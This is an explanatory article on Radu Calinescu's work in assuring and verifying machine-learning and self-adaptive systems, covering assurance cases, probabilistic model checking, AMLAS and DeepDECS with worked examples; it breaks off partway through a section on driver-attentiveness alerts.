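# Radu Calinescu on assuring and verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems

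## Who is Radu Calinescu, and what problem does his research address?

Radu Calinescu is a professor of computer science at the University of York in England. He works on how to show that software is safe enough to use when it has learned its behaviour from data or changes its own configuration while it runs. Engineers certify a conventional safety-critical system (one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause other serious harm) largely by writing down what it must do, building it to that specification and checking the result before it is used. But nobody writes down the behaviour of a neural network trained on images, and a system that reconfigures itself in service may, a month after its approval, be running in a configuration that no inspector has seen. Regulators still need grounds for deciding whether to allow such systems.

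Since the late 2000s, Calinescu and his co-authors have tried to provide those grounds by combining assurance cases, a tool from safety engineering, with probabilistic model checking, a tool from mathematical logic.

### Career

Calinescu earned his first degree in Iași, Romania, and then a doctorate in computation at Oxford. His doctoral dissertation won a Distinguished Dissertation Award from the British Computer Society. According to his University of York staff page, he worked for the company Sychron from 1999 to 2005, held research and teaching posts at Oxford until 2009, lectured at Aston University until 2012 and then moved to York as a senior lecturer.

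At York, his research widened from adaptive software to AI. A University of Sheffield biography lists him as leader of the Safety of AI theme in the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme and as principal investigator of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience. The node started in November 2020 and brought together five British universities, with over £3 million from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In the University of York's announcement of the award, *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020), Calinescu said that the limitations of current autonomous systems "prevent us from safely introducing them at present". He wanted systems that could cope with unexpected situations and also respect social, legal and ethical norms. The second aim later led to the work on SLEEC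 rules, which express such norms in a form that machines can check.

According to his home page, Calinescu's current team, Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems and Processes, works on the theory of probabilistic verification, methods for engineering and assuring AI systems, SLEEC norms, and applications in healthcare, assistive care and forest monitoring. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a UKRI-funded programme, presented him as one of twelve "AI Champions" at its *UKRI AI in Health Social Care Symposium* (2024); most of the others are clinicians. The champions' role is to lead the introduction of responsible AI in the National Health Service and the care sector, according to RAi UK's *AI Champions announced to drive responsible artificial intelligence in UK health*.

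Calinescu does almost all of his research with others. In February 2026, the repository White Rose Research Online listed 71 items under his name, all with co-authors.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* that operators and manufacturers already write such cases for nuclear plants, medical devices, air traffic control and defence equipment. Because the setting is part of the claim, a safety case for a vehicle on dry motorways does not show that the same vehicle is safe in snow.

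Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language that breaks a claim into sub-claims until each rests on evidence. The 2018 paper illustrates it with the software of a domestic-scale example, a heating system. The top-level goal reads "Heating system is safe". Beneath it stands a strategy, a note of how the argument proceeds, which here is to treat the system's functions one at a time. That yields three sub-claims on the second level:

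- the control function is safe, which simulation results support;
- the monitoring function is safe, which test results support;
- the two functions are independent, which a formal proof supports.

The third sub-claim is easy to forget, but the case fails without it. If a fault in the controller could also disable the monitor, the heating system would not be safe even if each function were safe on its own. GSN makes such gaps easier to see and has symbols for the context, assumptions and justifications on which a claim depends. A human reviewer still has to judge whether the sub-claims together are enough to establish the claim above them, because the notation cannot check this.

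This method is especially hard to apply to self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and their surroundings and change their own configuration while running. A test result describes the tested configuration, so once the system changes, part of the evidence no longer applies. People or software must then immediately produce new evidence to support the argument that operation is still safe.

### Probabilistic model checking

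The new evidence comes from models that express uncertainty as numbers. One such model, a Markov chain, represents a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the ULTIMATE verification framework, gives a small example in which an agent attempts a task. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, the agent either tries again from the start or gives up, each with probability 0.5, and giving up counts as failure.

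How likely is the agent to succeed in the end? Call that probability *x*. Success can come at once, with probability 0.8, or it can come after a timeout and a retry. The chance of a timeout followed by a retry is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a retry puts the agent back at the start, where its chance of eventual success is *x* again. So

*x* = 0.8 + 0.05*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.842. This one line accounts for every possible run, including those with a hundred timeouts in a row. Simulating the agent many times would only approximate the figure.

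Probabilistic model checking does the same for models with thousands or millions of states. It uses the model to compute the exact probability of a stated event, or the average use of a resource such as time or energy. An engineer writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, and a tool such as PRISM checks whether the model satisfies it. The model here would satisfy a requirement that the agent succeed with probability at least 0.84, but not one of at least 0.85.

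The computed figure is exact only for the model. If timeouts actually happen twice as often, and successes become correspondingly less frequent, the equation becomes *x* = 0.7 + 0.1*x* and the answer drops to about 0.778. The engineer also has to choose which details to leave out, because otherwise the number of states soon grows beyond what any tool can handle. For example, a model for studying a server's response time must include the length of the request queue but can ignore the disk space.

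### From the design office into the running system

Engineers traditionally ran these analyses before deployment, using their best estimates of the probabilities. In early work with Marta Kwiatkowska, one of the developers of PRISM, Calinescu instead ran the analysis during operation and used the results to guide the system's behavior.

The setting was autonomic computing, a research programme for computer systems that manage themselves. Its standard design is the monitor-analyse-plan-execute (MAPE) loop. A controller monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether the system still meets its objectives, plans a better configuration if it does not, and executes that plan before starting again. Calinescu and Kwiatkowska's 2009 paper *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems* described a general-purpose controller of this type that modelled the system as a Markov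 chain and used PRISM for the analysis.

Calinescu and Kwiatkowska's first case study was a disk drive. Putting an idle drive to sleep saves power, but waking it uses energy and delays requests. Every ten seconds, the controller used PRISM to compute the expected power use and queue length at the current request rate, for sleep probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. It then adopted the probability that best fit the user's chosen trade-off between power use and queue length. The analysis took under a second. In simulation, the controller outperformed two standard methods across a broad range of trade-offs, even with each of those methods at its best parameter setting. It had no advantage when the user cared almost only about speed, because the best policy is then never to put the drive to sleep.

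In a second simulated study, the controller divided servers among three clusters in a data centre, and each recalculation took up to 30 seconds. That delay was acceptable because preparing a server for a new cluster takes longer, but it would be too long for a braking car.

In *Dynamic QoS management and optimisation in service-based systems*, Calinescu, Grunske and colleagues (2011) present QoSMOS, a framework for software assembled from services that different providers offer over a network. "QoS" stands for quality of service, which includes reliability and response time. They tested the framework on a remote medical assistance system, where more is at stake than in a disk drive because a patient's life may depend on it. The system analyses a patient's data and, depending on the result, changes the medication, raises an alarm or does nothing. The patient can also raise the alarm directly.

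Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, an article for the general computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, worked through a simplified version with these requirements:

- the probability that a data analysis is followed by a failed alarm is at most 0.005;
- the probability that any service ever fails during the system's lifetime is at most 0.14;
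- the expected cost of handling a request is at most 10.

At first, the alarm service fails in 4% of calls and the analysis service in 0.15%, and 12% of completed analyses call for an alarm. The probability in the first requirement is therefore 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.0048, just within the limit. Then the alarm service starts to fail more often. The monitoring step updates its estimate of the failure rate by Bayesian learning, which combines the earlier estimate with each new observation. Once the estimate passes about 4.17%, the system no longer meets the first requirement. The planning step then checks the alternative services and finds a combination that meets all the requirements, and the system switches to it.

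Some violations can be identified before they do any damage. For example, if the alarm fails when a patient presses the button, the event does not count towards the first requirement because no data analysis was involved. However, it raises the estimated failure rate and can show that the next alarm after an analysis would be too unreliable. Calinescu and colleagues call this predicting a violation, as opposed to detecting one.

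However, the system can switch only as quickly as it can estimate the failure rate. When the true rate is near 4%, a plain frequency count needs roughly 13,000 observed calls before its statistical error shrinks to the width of the margin in this example. A jump to 10% would show within about a hundred calls. This kind of runtime verification therefore detects a sudden breakdown much sooner than a gradual decline, and during the delay the system may violate its requirements without any sign of it.

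Speed was the other difficulty. In his 2011 talk, *Quantitative Verification of Adaptive IT Systems*, Calinescu said that verifying the medical workflow took up to a few seconds, and that the time grew in proportion to the number of requirements but exponentially with the number of operations and services. He described the approach as proven so far on small and medium-sized systems. One remedy was to have a tool derive a formula for the result in advance. In the example above, the formula is a product that depends on the two failure rates, so updating the answer means putting in new numbers. Another remedy was to recompute only the parts of a model that a change affects. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* reports that this cut verification time by up to two orders of magnitude.

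The 2012 article also presented the approach in its general form, under the name quantitative verification at runtime. Later papers call it runtime quantitative verification. It borrows a scheme from requirements engineering. Let *S* be the specification of the software, *D* the assumptions about the world in which it will work, and *R* the requirements. The engineer must show that *S* and *D* together entail *R*. After release, the software can still fail because it does not match *S*, because the world departs from *D*, or because *R* never captured what people wanted. Runtime verification addresses the second case by keeping *D* up to date and looking for a new *S* when the old one no longer suffices.

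The paper says the method supplies "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software complies with its requirements. That claim is too strong for the real world, because the proof holds only for the model. Monitoring can correct only the numbers that the modeller made adjustable, so it cannot account for a hazard that has no state in the Markov chain.

### Joining the two tools

Simos Gerasimou, whose doctorate Calinescu supervised at York, worked on scaling runtime quantitative verification to larger systems. Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, wrote that the method needed so much computing time and memory that it could handle only small systems and parameter changes. He stored recent results for reuse, computed responses to likely changes in advance, and used evolutionary algorithms to search large sets of configurations without examining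 them all.

Gerasimou also co-wrote the 2018 paper on assurance cases, which combines the two lines of work. In its method, ENTRUST, engineers verify the controller before deployment and write a GSN argument with gaps for evidence about whichever configuration the system will later select. Each time the system adapts, automatic verification at runtime produces that evidence and completes the argument. Calinescu and colleagues tried ENTRUST on two proof-of-concept systems: an unmanned underwater vehicle, which adapts by changing speed and switching sensors on and off, and a foreign-exchange trading system, which adapts by changing the services it uses.

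ENTRUST assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct to begin with, and relies on established assurance processes to justify that assumption. This is reasonable for conventional software, but there were no established processes for systems containing neural networks. Colin Paterson, another of Calinescu's doctoral students at York, later wrote a survey of the machine-learning lifecycle with him and Rob Ashmore, setting out what such a process would have to cover.

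## What evidence should a machine-learning component have before it is trusted?

A neural network that recognises road signs has a large collection of labelled photographs instead of a written specification. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that such data encode the requirements, so anyone who claims the component is safe has to defend the data as well as the finished model.

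Their survey, published in a journal in 2021, divides the life of a learned component into four stages. In data management, engineers collect, label and enlarge the data sets. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In model verification, they check the trained model on data not used in training. In model deployment, they build the model into a system, monitor it and update it. For each stage, the survey describes the properties the output should have, the methods available at the time and the problems still unsolved, which total 35 across the four stages.

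### What the data must cover

Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data match the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system must work. A dataset of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. Leakage can also make data irrelevant. If patients who already have a diagnosis have distinctive identifiers, a network can learn to predict the diagnosis from the identifier, which makes it very accurate in testing but useless for new patients.

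Balance depends on counts within the data set, whereas completeness depends on how the data set compares with the world. A set with a thousand photographs of every sign is balanced, but it is incomplete if they were all taken in sunshine. Any feature can be unbalanced, such as age in a study whose volunteers are nearly all between 20 and 40. Counting reveals the imbalance, but Ashmore and colleagues listed both its effect on the model and how to correct it as unsolved problems. Accuracy concerns sensors and labels. Two people labelling the same data may well disagree on whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

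Completeness is the hardest of the four. The survey defines it against the input domain, which is everything the software can accept. For small grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades each, the number of possible inputs has more than 157,000 digits, and almost all of them look like static. Three much smaller regions matter:

- the operational domain contains the inputs that the environment can produce;
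- the failure domain contains the inputs that arise when another part of the system has broken;
- the adversarial domain contains the inputs that an attacker might supply.

A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain and a cracked lens to the failure domain, even if the two images look much alike. The distinction is useful because engineers search the two domains differently. To find failures, they go through the system's architecture part by part. They can exclude any failure that never reaches the model, for instance because the system cuts off a camera that fails its self-test. For the rest, they usually have to create artificial images because breaking real equipment is costly or dangerous. They can't check the outside world part by part, so they rely on domain experts and on statistical searches for large regions of possible inputs with no samples. The third domain covers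 attacks, and nobody can list those that have not been invented yet. The survey lists unsolved problems in all three domains.

### From trained model to working part

The survey names ten more properties for the other three stages:

| Stage | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model learning | Performant | The model does well on measures that matter in its system |
| | Robust | It copes with inputs unlike its training data, such as a flooded road |
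| | Reusable | Other systems can use the model or parts of it |
| | Interpretable | People can analyse why it gave an output |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover every requirement and operating condition |
| | Contextually relevant | The checks concern real conditions, such as weather, more than abstract ones, such as image contrast |
| | Comprehensible | The people who rely on the results can follow them and see their limits |
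| Model deployment | Fit for purpose | The model performs in this system as it did in verification |
| | Tolerated | The system copes when the model is occasionally wrong |
| | Adaptable | Engineers can readily change the model after deployment |

"Tolerated" means that the rest of the system must detect a learned component's wrong outputs and replace them, perhaps with the last good value or a simpler program's answer, because learned components will usually be less reliable than conventional ones. Engineers could also run several models and combine their answers. But models trained on the same data may fail on the same inputs, and the survey lists how independent such models are as another unsolved problem.

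The 2019 survey's account of methods is now out of date, and some of the problems it listed have shrunk. At the time, formal verification could prove that tiny changes to an image's pixels would not alter a network's answer, but this gave engineers little information about the effects of rain or fog. A later tool, DeepCert, measures how much fog a network can withstand, and other researchers have extended formal verification to the boxes that a detector draws around objects. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, including Calinescu, describe both advances in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). They add that formal proofs of robustness still do not scale to many of the networks used in industry. Their open questions are how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements and monitor a component throughout its life, and all three closely resemble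 entries on the 2019 list.

### A stop sign, from hazard to road

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), again including Calinescu, added a method for arguing from these properties to safety. AMLAS puts two stages before the survey's four. Engineers first establish which safety requirements apply to the component, then translate them into requirements that a model can meet. Each of the six stages ends with a pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, an argument template that engineers fill in with their project's evidence. Together, the completed patterns form the component's safety case.

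Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a worked example of a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The figures in the example do not come from a real vehicle.

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Engineers decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. The camera sees each sign in many video frames, so the limit per sign becomes a limit per frame. The car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions determine how early it must see the sign. The detector must therefore:

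- detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames within 80 metres of it;
- report a non-existent stop sign in less than 1% of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is there because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

These figures make sense only for a particular car. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate allows a false stop sign roughly every three seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. It could wait for five detections in a row, since five false ones would almost never occur together if the errors were independent. But they probably aren't independent, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

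In the second stage, the engineers translate the three requirements into mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false alarms and position errors. The example requires a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The score measures position by how much the predicted and true boxes overlap in the image, so the engineers also have to show that an acceptable overlap keeps the error on the road within 1.2 metres.

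This translation is the weakest step in the example. Ashmore and colleagues had warned that aggregated measures work only in the simplest scenarios, and Paterson and colleagues themselves write that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety. A component that misses too many signs can still get a good combined score because it raises few false alarms. AMLAS requires engineers to check, by expert review or simulation, that the new requirement satisfies the original ones, but the example does not include this check.

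The listed conditions give 1,728 combinations, from clear weather and an undamaged sign to the worst case of every condition, and the data set needs samples of every combination that can really occur. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads do not have. They merge the scarce warnings about particular animals into one class and discard some of the overabundant speed-limit signs. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. Showing that synthetic data represent the real conditions is one of the survey's unsolved problems.

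To save time, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and they log the reason for each choice. Several candidates meet the requirements, and the developers pick the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. Verification must be independent of development. It uses unseen images with a deliberately high share of hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. In an illustrative DeepCert result, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. If fog in normal operation never exceeds that level, the engineers can claim that the detector is robust to fog. However, DeepCert's guarantee covers only the images in the verification set, and only fog of the kind the tool models.

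Finally, the engineers move the detector to the car's computer, where a lighter software library stores the network's weights less precisely. This can make detection worse, so they repeat the verification there. Once the car is on the road, monitors check whether the detector still meets its requirements and whether the car has left the conditions assumed in the safety case.

### Who has used AMLAS

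Developers and researchers have applied AMLAS to several real projects. One is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part was defining the unsafe treatments and working out how the software could contribute to them, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together. Another team used AMLAS for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and reported similar lessons about context and the need to repeat stages. According to McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, none of AMLAS's developers were on that team.

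A third project concerned satellite wildfire alerts, for which the two main hazards are a missed fire and a false alarm. Craft Prospect, a space company that took part, says in a statement in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that it first applied AMLAS to a simulated mission and has since used it in other work. Paterson and colleagues also report that AMLAS has supported guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, and from England's National Health Service, as well as an international specification for AI in road vehicles.

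This evidence shows that people outside York can use AMLAS and find it worthwhile. Paterson and colleagues call it evidence of applicability and say they are still evaluating how well AMLAS works. They cite no comparison of systems developed with and without AMLAS, which would be needed to show that it prevents accidents.

### Evidence that arrives during operation

AMLAS produces most of its evidence before deployment. ENTRUST, the earlier method for self-adaptive systems, deliberately leaves part of the argument open until the system is running. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate it on an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that can all measure the same property of the ocean, such as its salinity. In choosing its speed and active sensors, the vehicle has four requirements to meet:

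- it takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres;
- its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres;
- among the configurations that meet both limits, it uses the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy and travel time;
- if it finds no such configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it stops.

Engineers can prove before launch that the controller meets the last requirement, because the proof holds however the sensors perform. They can't get evidence for the other three until the vehicle has data on how its sensors are performing.

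Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second, and sensor 3 drops to one a second. With its original settings, the vehicle would take only 13 measurements per 10 metres. The controller analyses 147 configurations, pairing each of 21 speeds with each of seven sensor combinations. It raises the speed to 3.2 metres per second and replaces sensor 3 with sensor 1, which is faster but uses more energy per measurement. In the 3.1 seconds or so that the vehicle now needs to cover 10 metres, the two sensors take about 28 measurements and use about 77 joules. Up to eight of those measurements can be inaccurate without breaking the first requirement. The software stores the completed assurance case for later inspection.

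Calinescu and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, with sensors that degraded and recovered. They also ran 30 experiments for each number of sensors from three to six, with random values for energy use and priorities. The controller found a valid configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise the vehicle stopped. The analysis took under 1.5 seconds with three sensors, and under two seconds for the foreign-exchange system, which chooses among 64 configurations and skips a trade if it finds no valid one in time. Analysis time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so this version suits systems with at most a few hundred configurations.

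These are good results for a prototype, but the developers did the evaluation themselves, and they wrote that ENTRUST still needed real-world tests before anyone could approach a regulator. The controller monitors how often each sensor takes a measurement, so it would not detect a sensor that kept its usual rate but returned wrong values. Neural networks commonly fail in this way, because an image classifier gives an answer for every image, even when that answer is wrong.

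### What a regulator can ask for

Calinescu and his co-authors hold that a learned component can be called safe only in the context where it is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home. A physically identical robot may work in a factory, but the hazards and precautions are different. The AMLAS guidance applies the same idea to requirements. They can be less demanding if a conventional component provides a backup, and they must take account of any human supervisor, including people's tendency to trust machines too much.

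The component's safety case must therefore fit into one for the whole system. York's framework for building that wider case is SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments). In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, Hawkins describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. In SACE's eight phases, engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, work out how the system should stay safe, set its requirements, assure its design, manage failures, plan for operation outside the intended context and verify the result. The seventh phase is necessary because a vehicle may leave its intended context at a moment when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

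SACE supplements established safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues point out that autonomous trains have run safely for years on London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Old principles, such as searching for single points of failure, apply equally to a self-driving car. But the car also operates in an open environment, with goals that are not fully specified and functions learned from data.

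McDermid and colleagues criticise existing standards for autonomous systems, most of which set goals. In their view, these standards and general frameworks usually lack objective criteria for judging compliance. They also doubt the value of numbered "levels of autonomy" and would rather assess risk directly, since a car that shares control with its driver may be more dangerous than one that drives itself entirely. They call for urgent work towards consensus, because differing local rules would burden both developers and regulators.

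Their own approach has the weakness they criticise, since they admit it is "not precise about the level of evidence needed". A regulator who adopts AMLAS and SACE gets a thorough list of questions to ask but no standard for deciding whether the answers are good enough.

### Can a good argument mislead?

A safety case can be well formed and still be wrong. The people who write it usually want their system approved, so they have a reason to look for evidence that supports it, and the notation cannot show whether that evidence is good. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can create danger by reusing a ready-made argument pattern where it does not fit. The top AMLAS pattern assumes that the wider safety process has already found the right requirements. To keep the diagram readable, it also leaves out the arguments that the descriptions of the system and its environment are adequate.

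The developers of a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer had applied AMLAS, but deployment revealed hazards that they had not identified at the design stage. In one, the software correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that the method led the team to find this hazard, because AMLAS requires monitoring after deployment and a review of the hazard analysis when something unexpected happens. They can add that reviewers can challenge an assumption only if developers write it down. In addition to good test results, the AMLAS verification pattern requires engineers to argue that the test data are adequate and that any formal model represents the real network well enough.

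These replies address hidden assumptions well but weak evidence less well, because without a pass mark two competent reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same case.

All of this work concerns components with a fairly narrow task. Paterson and colleagues say they deal mainly with traditional machine learning, such as networks that classify images, and not with large language models. The method would be hard to transfer to those models. Engineers can say when a stop-sign detector is right and list the weather it will face, but a chatbot's operational domain includes nearly anything a person might type. McDermid and colleagues suggest only that AMLAS, together with their work on ethical arguments, might be useful for stand-alone AI systems. Some of Calinescu's York colleagues have since gone further in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025),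 which proposes a whole-system safety argument for AI systems. Calinescu is not among its authors, and he does not appear to have taken a public position on how governments should regulate general-purpose AI.

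## How can a system be verified when its perception makes mistakes?

A safety case for a stop-sign detector might establish that it misses 5% of signs. Engineers can add this figure to a Markov chain of the whole system to find out how dangerous it makes the car. But the result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the chain, which usually come from experts or logs, and nobody knows exactly how inaccurate those are.

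Small errors in the inputs to a calculation can cause large errors in its result. Suppose a robot repeats a task until it succeeds. If its estimated success rate is 1%, the calculation gives an average of 100 attempts, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the robot needs 200.

### Ranges instead of single figures

*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) introduced FACT, a method that gives the result of model checking as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses.

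The engineer gives FACT a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are unknown, along with a required property, a confidence level and counts of how often the system took each transition. FACT first derives a formula for the property in terms of the unknown probabilities. It then uses the counts to compute an interval for each unknown probability, and finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take within those intervals.

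The 2015 paper gives the example of a web application whose cache server is worth keeping if it answers at least 2% of all requests by itself. This share is the probability that a request is for stored content multiplied by the probability that the cache holds that content. In the logs, 3,174 of 5,884 requests were for stored content, and the cache held it in 187 cases, or 3.2% of all requests. The first 95% interval runs from 1.95% to 4.61%, so the requirement might not hold. FACT then searches for a better way to divide the permitted error between the two probabilities. The new interval, from 2.08% to 4.49%, lies just above the 2% minimum. Strictly, the 95% guarantee applies to a division chosen in advance, and FACT chooses it after seeing the counts, so this narrow pass should be treated with some caution.

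*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) points out that with few observations, the interval is often too wide to show whether a requirement is met. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports two more problems. FACT scaled poorly, and for very small probabilities its intervals did not always widen as the confidence level rose. The paper tentatively attributes this to FACT's numerical optimiser. The second problem matters for safety work, where the probability of an accident is usually very small.

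### Accidents that have never happened

A robot on a difficult mission collects few observations, and it should never encounter the worst events at all. Zhao, Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues (2023) therefore use different methods to estimate regular events and one-off events in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

For regular events, such as failed attempts at a task, the method combines a range of expert opinion with what the robot observes. Suppose experts expect between two and four failures an hour, and this opinion is given the same weight as ten hours of observation. If the robot then fails 50 times in its first ten hours, or five times an hour, the new range is halfway between opinion and observation, at 3.5 to 4.5 failures an hour.

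If an accident has never happened, any estimate of its rate depends heavily on prior opinion. Standard Bayesian methods need a complete probability distribution for the unknown rate, which is hard to justify. The new method needs only a few statements from engineers, for instance that there is an 88% chance that the rate is below a certain bound. It then uses the accident-free time so far to compute the lowest and highest estimates that any distribution consistent with those statements could give. Safe operation lowers the highest estimate, but never below the smallest bound the engineers stated at the start.

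Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail or, very rarely, cause catastrophic damage. The probability of such damage during the mission must be at most 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed what is left in the battery. Within these limits, the vehicle should clean as many chains as possible.

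Before each attempt, the software updates its estimates and checks the possible plans for the remaining chains. At the third chain, all eight plans met the limits, and the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time the vehicle reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one already clean.

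This was a single simulated mission, so it can't show how often the ranges would contain the true rates at sea. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that building the model takes expertise, that the computation grows with the number of unknown rates, and that even vague prior opinions can be hard to obtain.

Bayesian estimates also react slowly to sudden changes, because old observations outweigh new ones. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020). The estimated range normally narrows as data accumulate. If it widens, the data conflict with the prior belief, and the software searches past observations for the most likely moment of change. It then starts a new range from the later observations and corrects the estimates made since that moment.

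In one test, a probability jumped from 0.3 to 0.7 at observation 500. The detector reacted at observation 690 and dated the change to observation 504. It did not detect a jump to 0.5 until observation 976, and it missed both a jump to 0.4 and a jump to 0.7 that lasted only 100 observations. It detected the jump to 0.4 when it used only the latest 500 observations, and the start of the short jump when it used narrower prior ranges. But with both adjustments, it raised four false alarms in a run where nothing had changed.

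Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how fast observations arrive. A sensor that takes four readings a second supplies 190 observations in under a minute, but a robot that cleans six chains will never collect that many.

### Putting the network's mistakes into the model

The underwater study assumes that the vehicle always knows its true state, including whether a chain is clean. A robot that relies on a neural network to perceive its surroundings lacks this certainty. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that allows for the network's mistakes during controller synthesis, the automatic search for decision rules that meet stated requirements. According to the University of York, the method came from the team behind Safe-SCAD, a project on cars that share control with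 their drivers.

In the first of the paper's two studies, a mobile robot travels between waypoints, for example in a warehouse, and may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether the robot proceeds or waits. The probability of a collision-free journey must be at least 0.9.

First, the engineers run the trained network on test data and sort its outputs by whether they pass extra checks. One check requires the network's confidence, after calibration, to be at least 80%. Another requires that no tiny change to the input would alter the answer. Both are fast enough to run during operation, so the controller can treat outputs that pass differently from those that fail. The confidence check alone passed 28,843 of 49,000 test outputs, and accuracy differed between the two groups:

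| True situation | Network correct, output passed | Network correct, output failed |
|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 93% | 89% |
| Not on a collision course | 95% | 50% |

The controller has access only to the network's output, not the true situation. In the test data, an output of "no collision course" was wrong 0.7% of the time when it passed the check and 4% of the time when it did not.

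Second, an engineer models the robot as a Markov chain, assuming perfect perception, which takes a few hours for a small or medium-sized system. A software tool then adds the measured error rates of each group. The resulting model represents the true situation and the network's prediction separately, and the controller's decisions can depend only on the prediction and the results of the checks.

Third, a search program tries out controllers. After each kind of output, the controller makes the robot wait with some probability. With one check there are four kinds of output, so trying each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. PRISM computes the collision risk and travel time for each one. The program discards those that miss the 0.9 requirement, then keeps only those that can't be made safer without lengthening the journey. The user picks one of these.

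In the robot study, using both checks gave the best trade-offs between safety and speed, and using none gave the worst. Most of the gain came from the first check. Calinescu and colleagues also synthesised controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. Because the network raised many false alarms, this assumption made journeys look more dangerous than they were, and only two of the controllers appeared to meet the requirement.

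Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the search still includes controllers that don't use it. This is true if the error rates are exact. But DeepDECS uses a single number for each measured rate, which is the weakness that FACT addresses. Each added check also divides the test data into smaller groups, whose error rates are less certain.

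### Keeping a driver attentive

The second study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask its driver to take over. A network uses data such as eye movements and heart rate to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic (touch) alerts. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) described an earlier version of this controller without the network.

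Constant alerts would keep the driver attentive but would be very annoying. The requirements therefore limit risk to 100 and nuisance to 6,000, on the model's own scales, over a 45-minute trip, and include finding the best trade-offs between the two. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones by repeatedly varying and recombining the best candidates. It ran for five hours on five processors.

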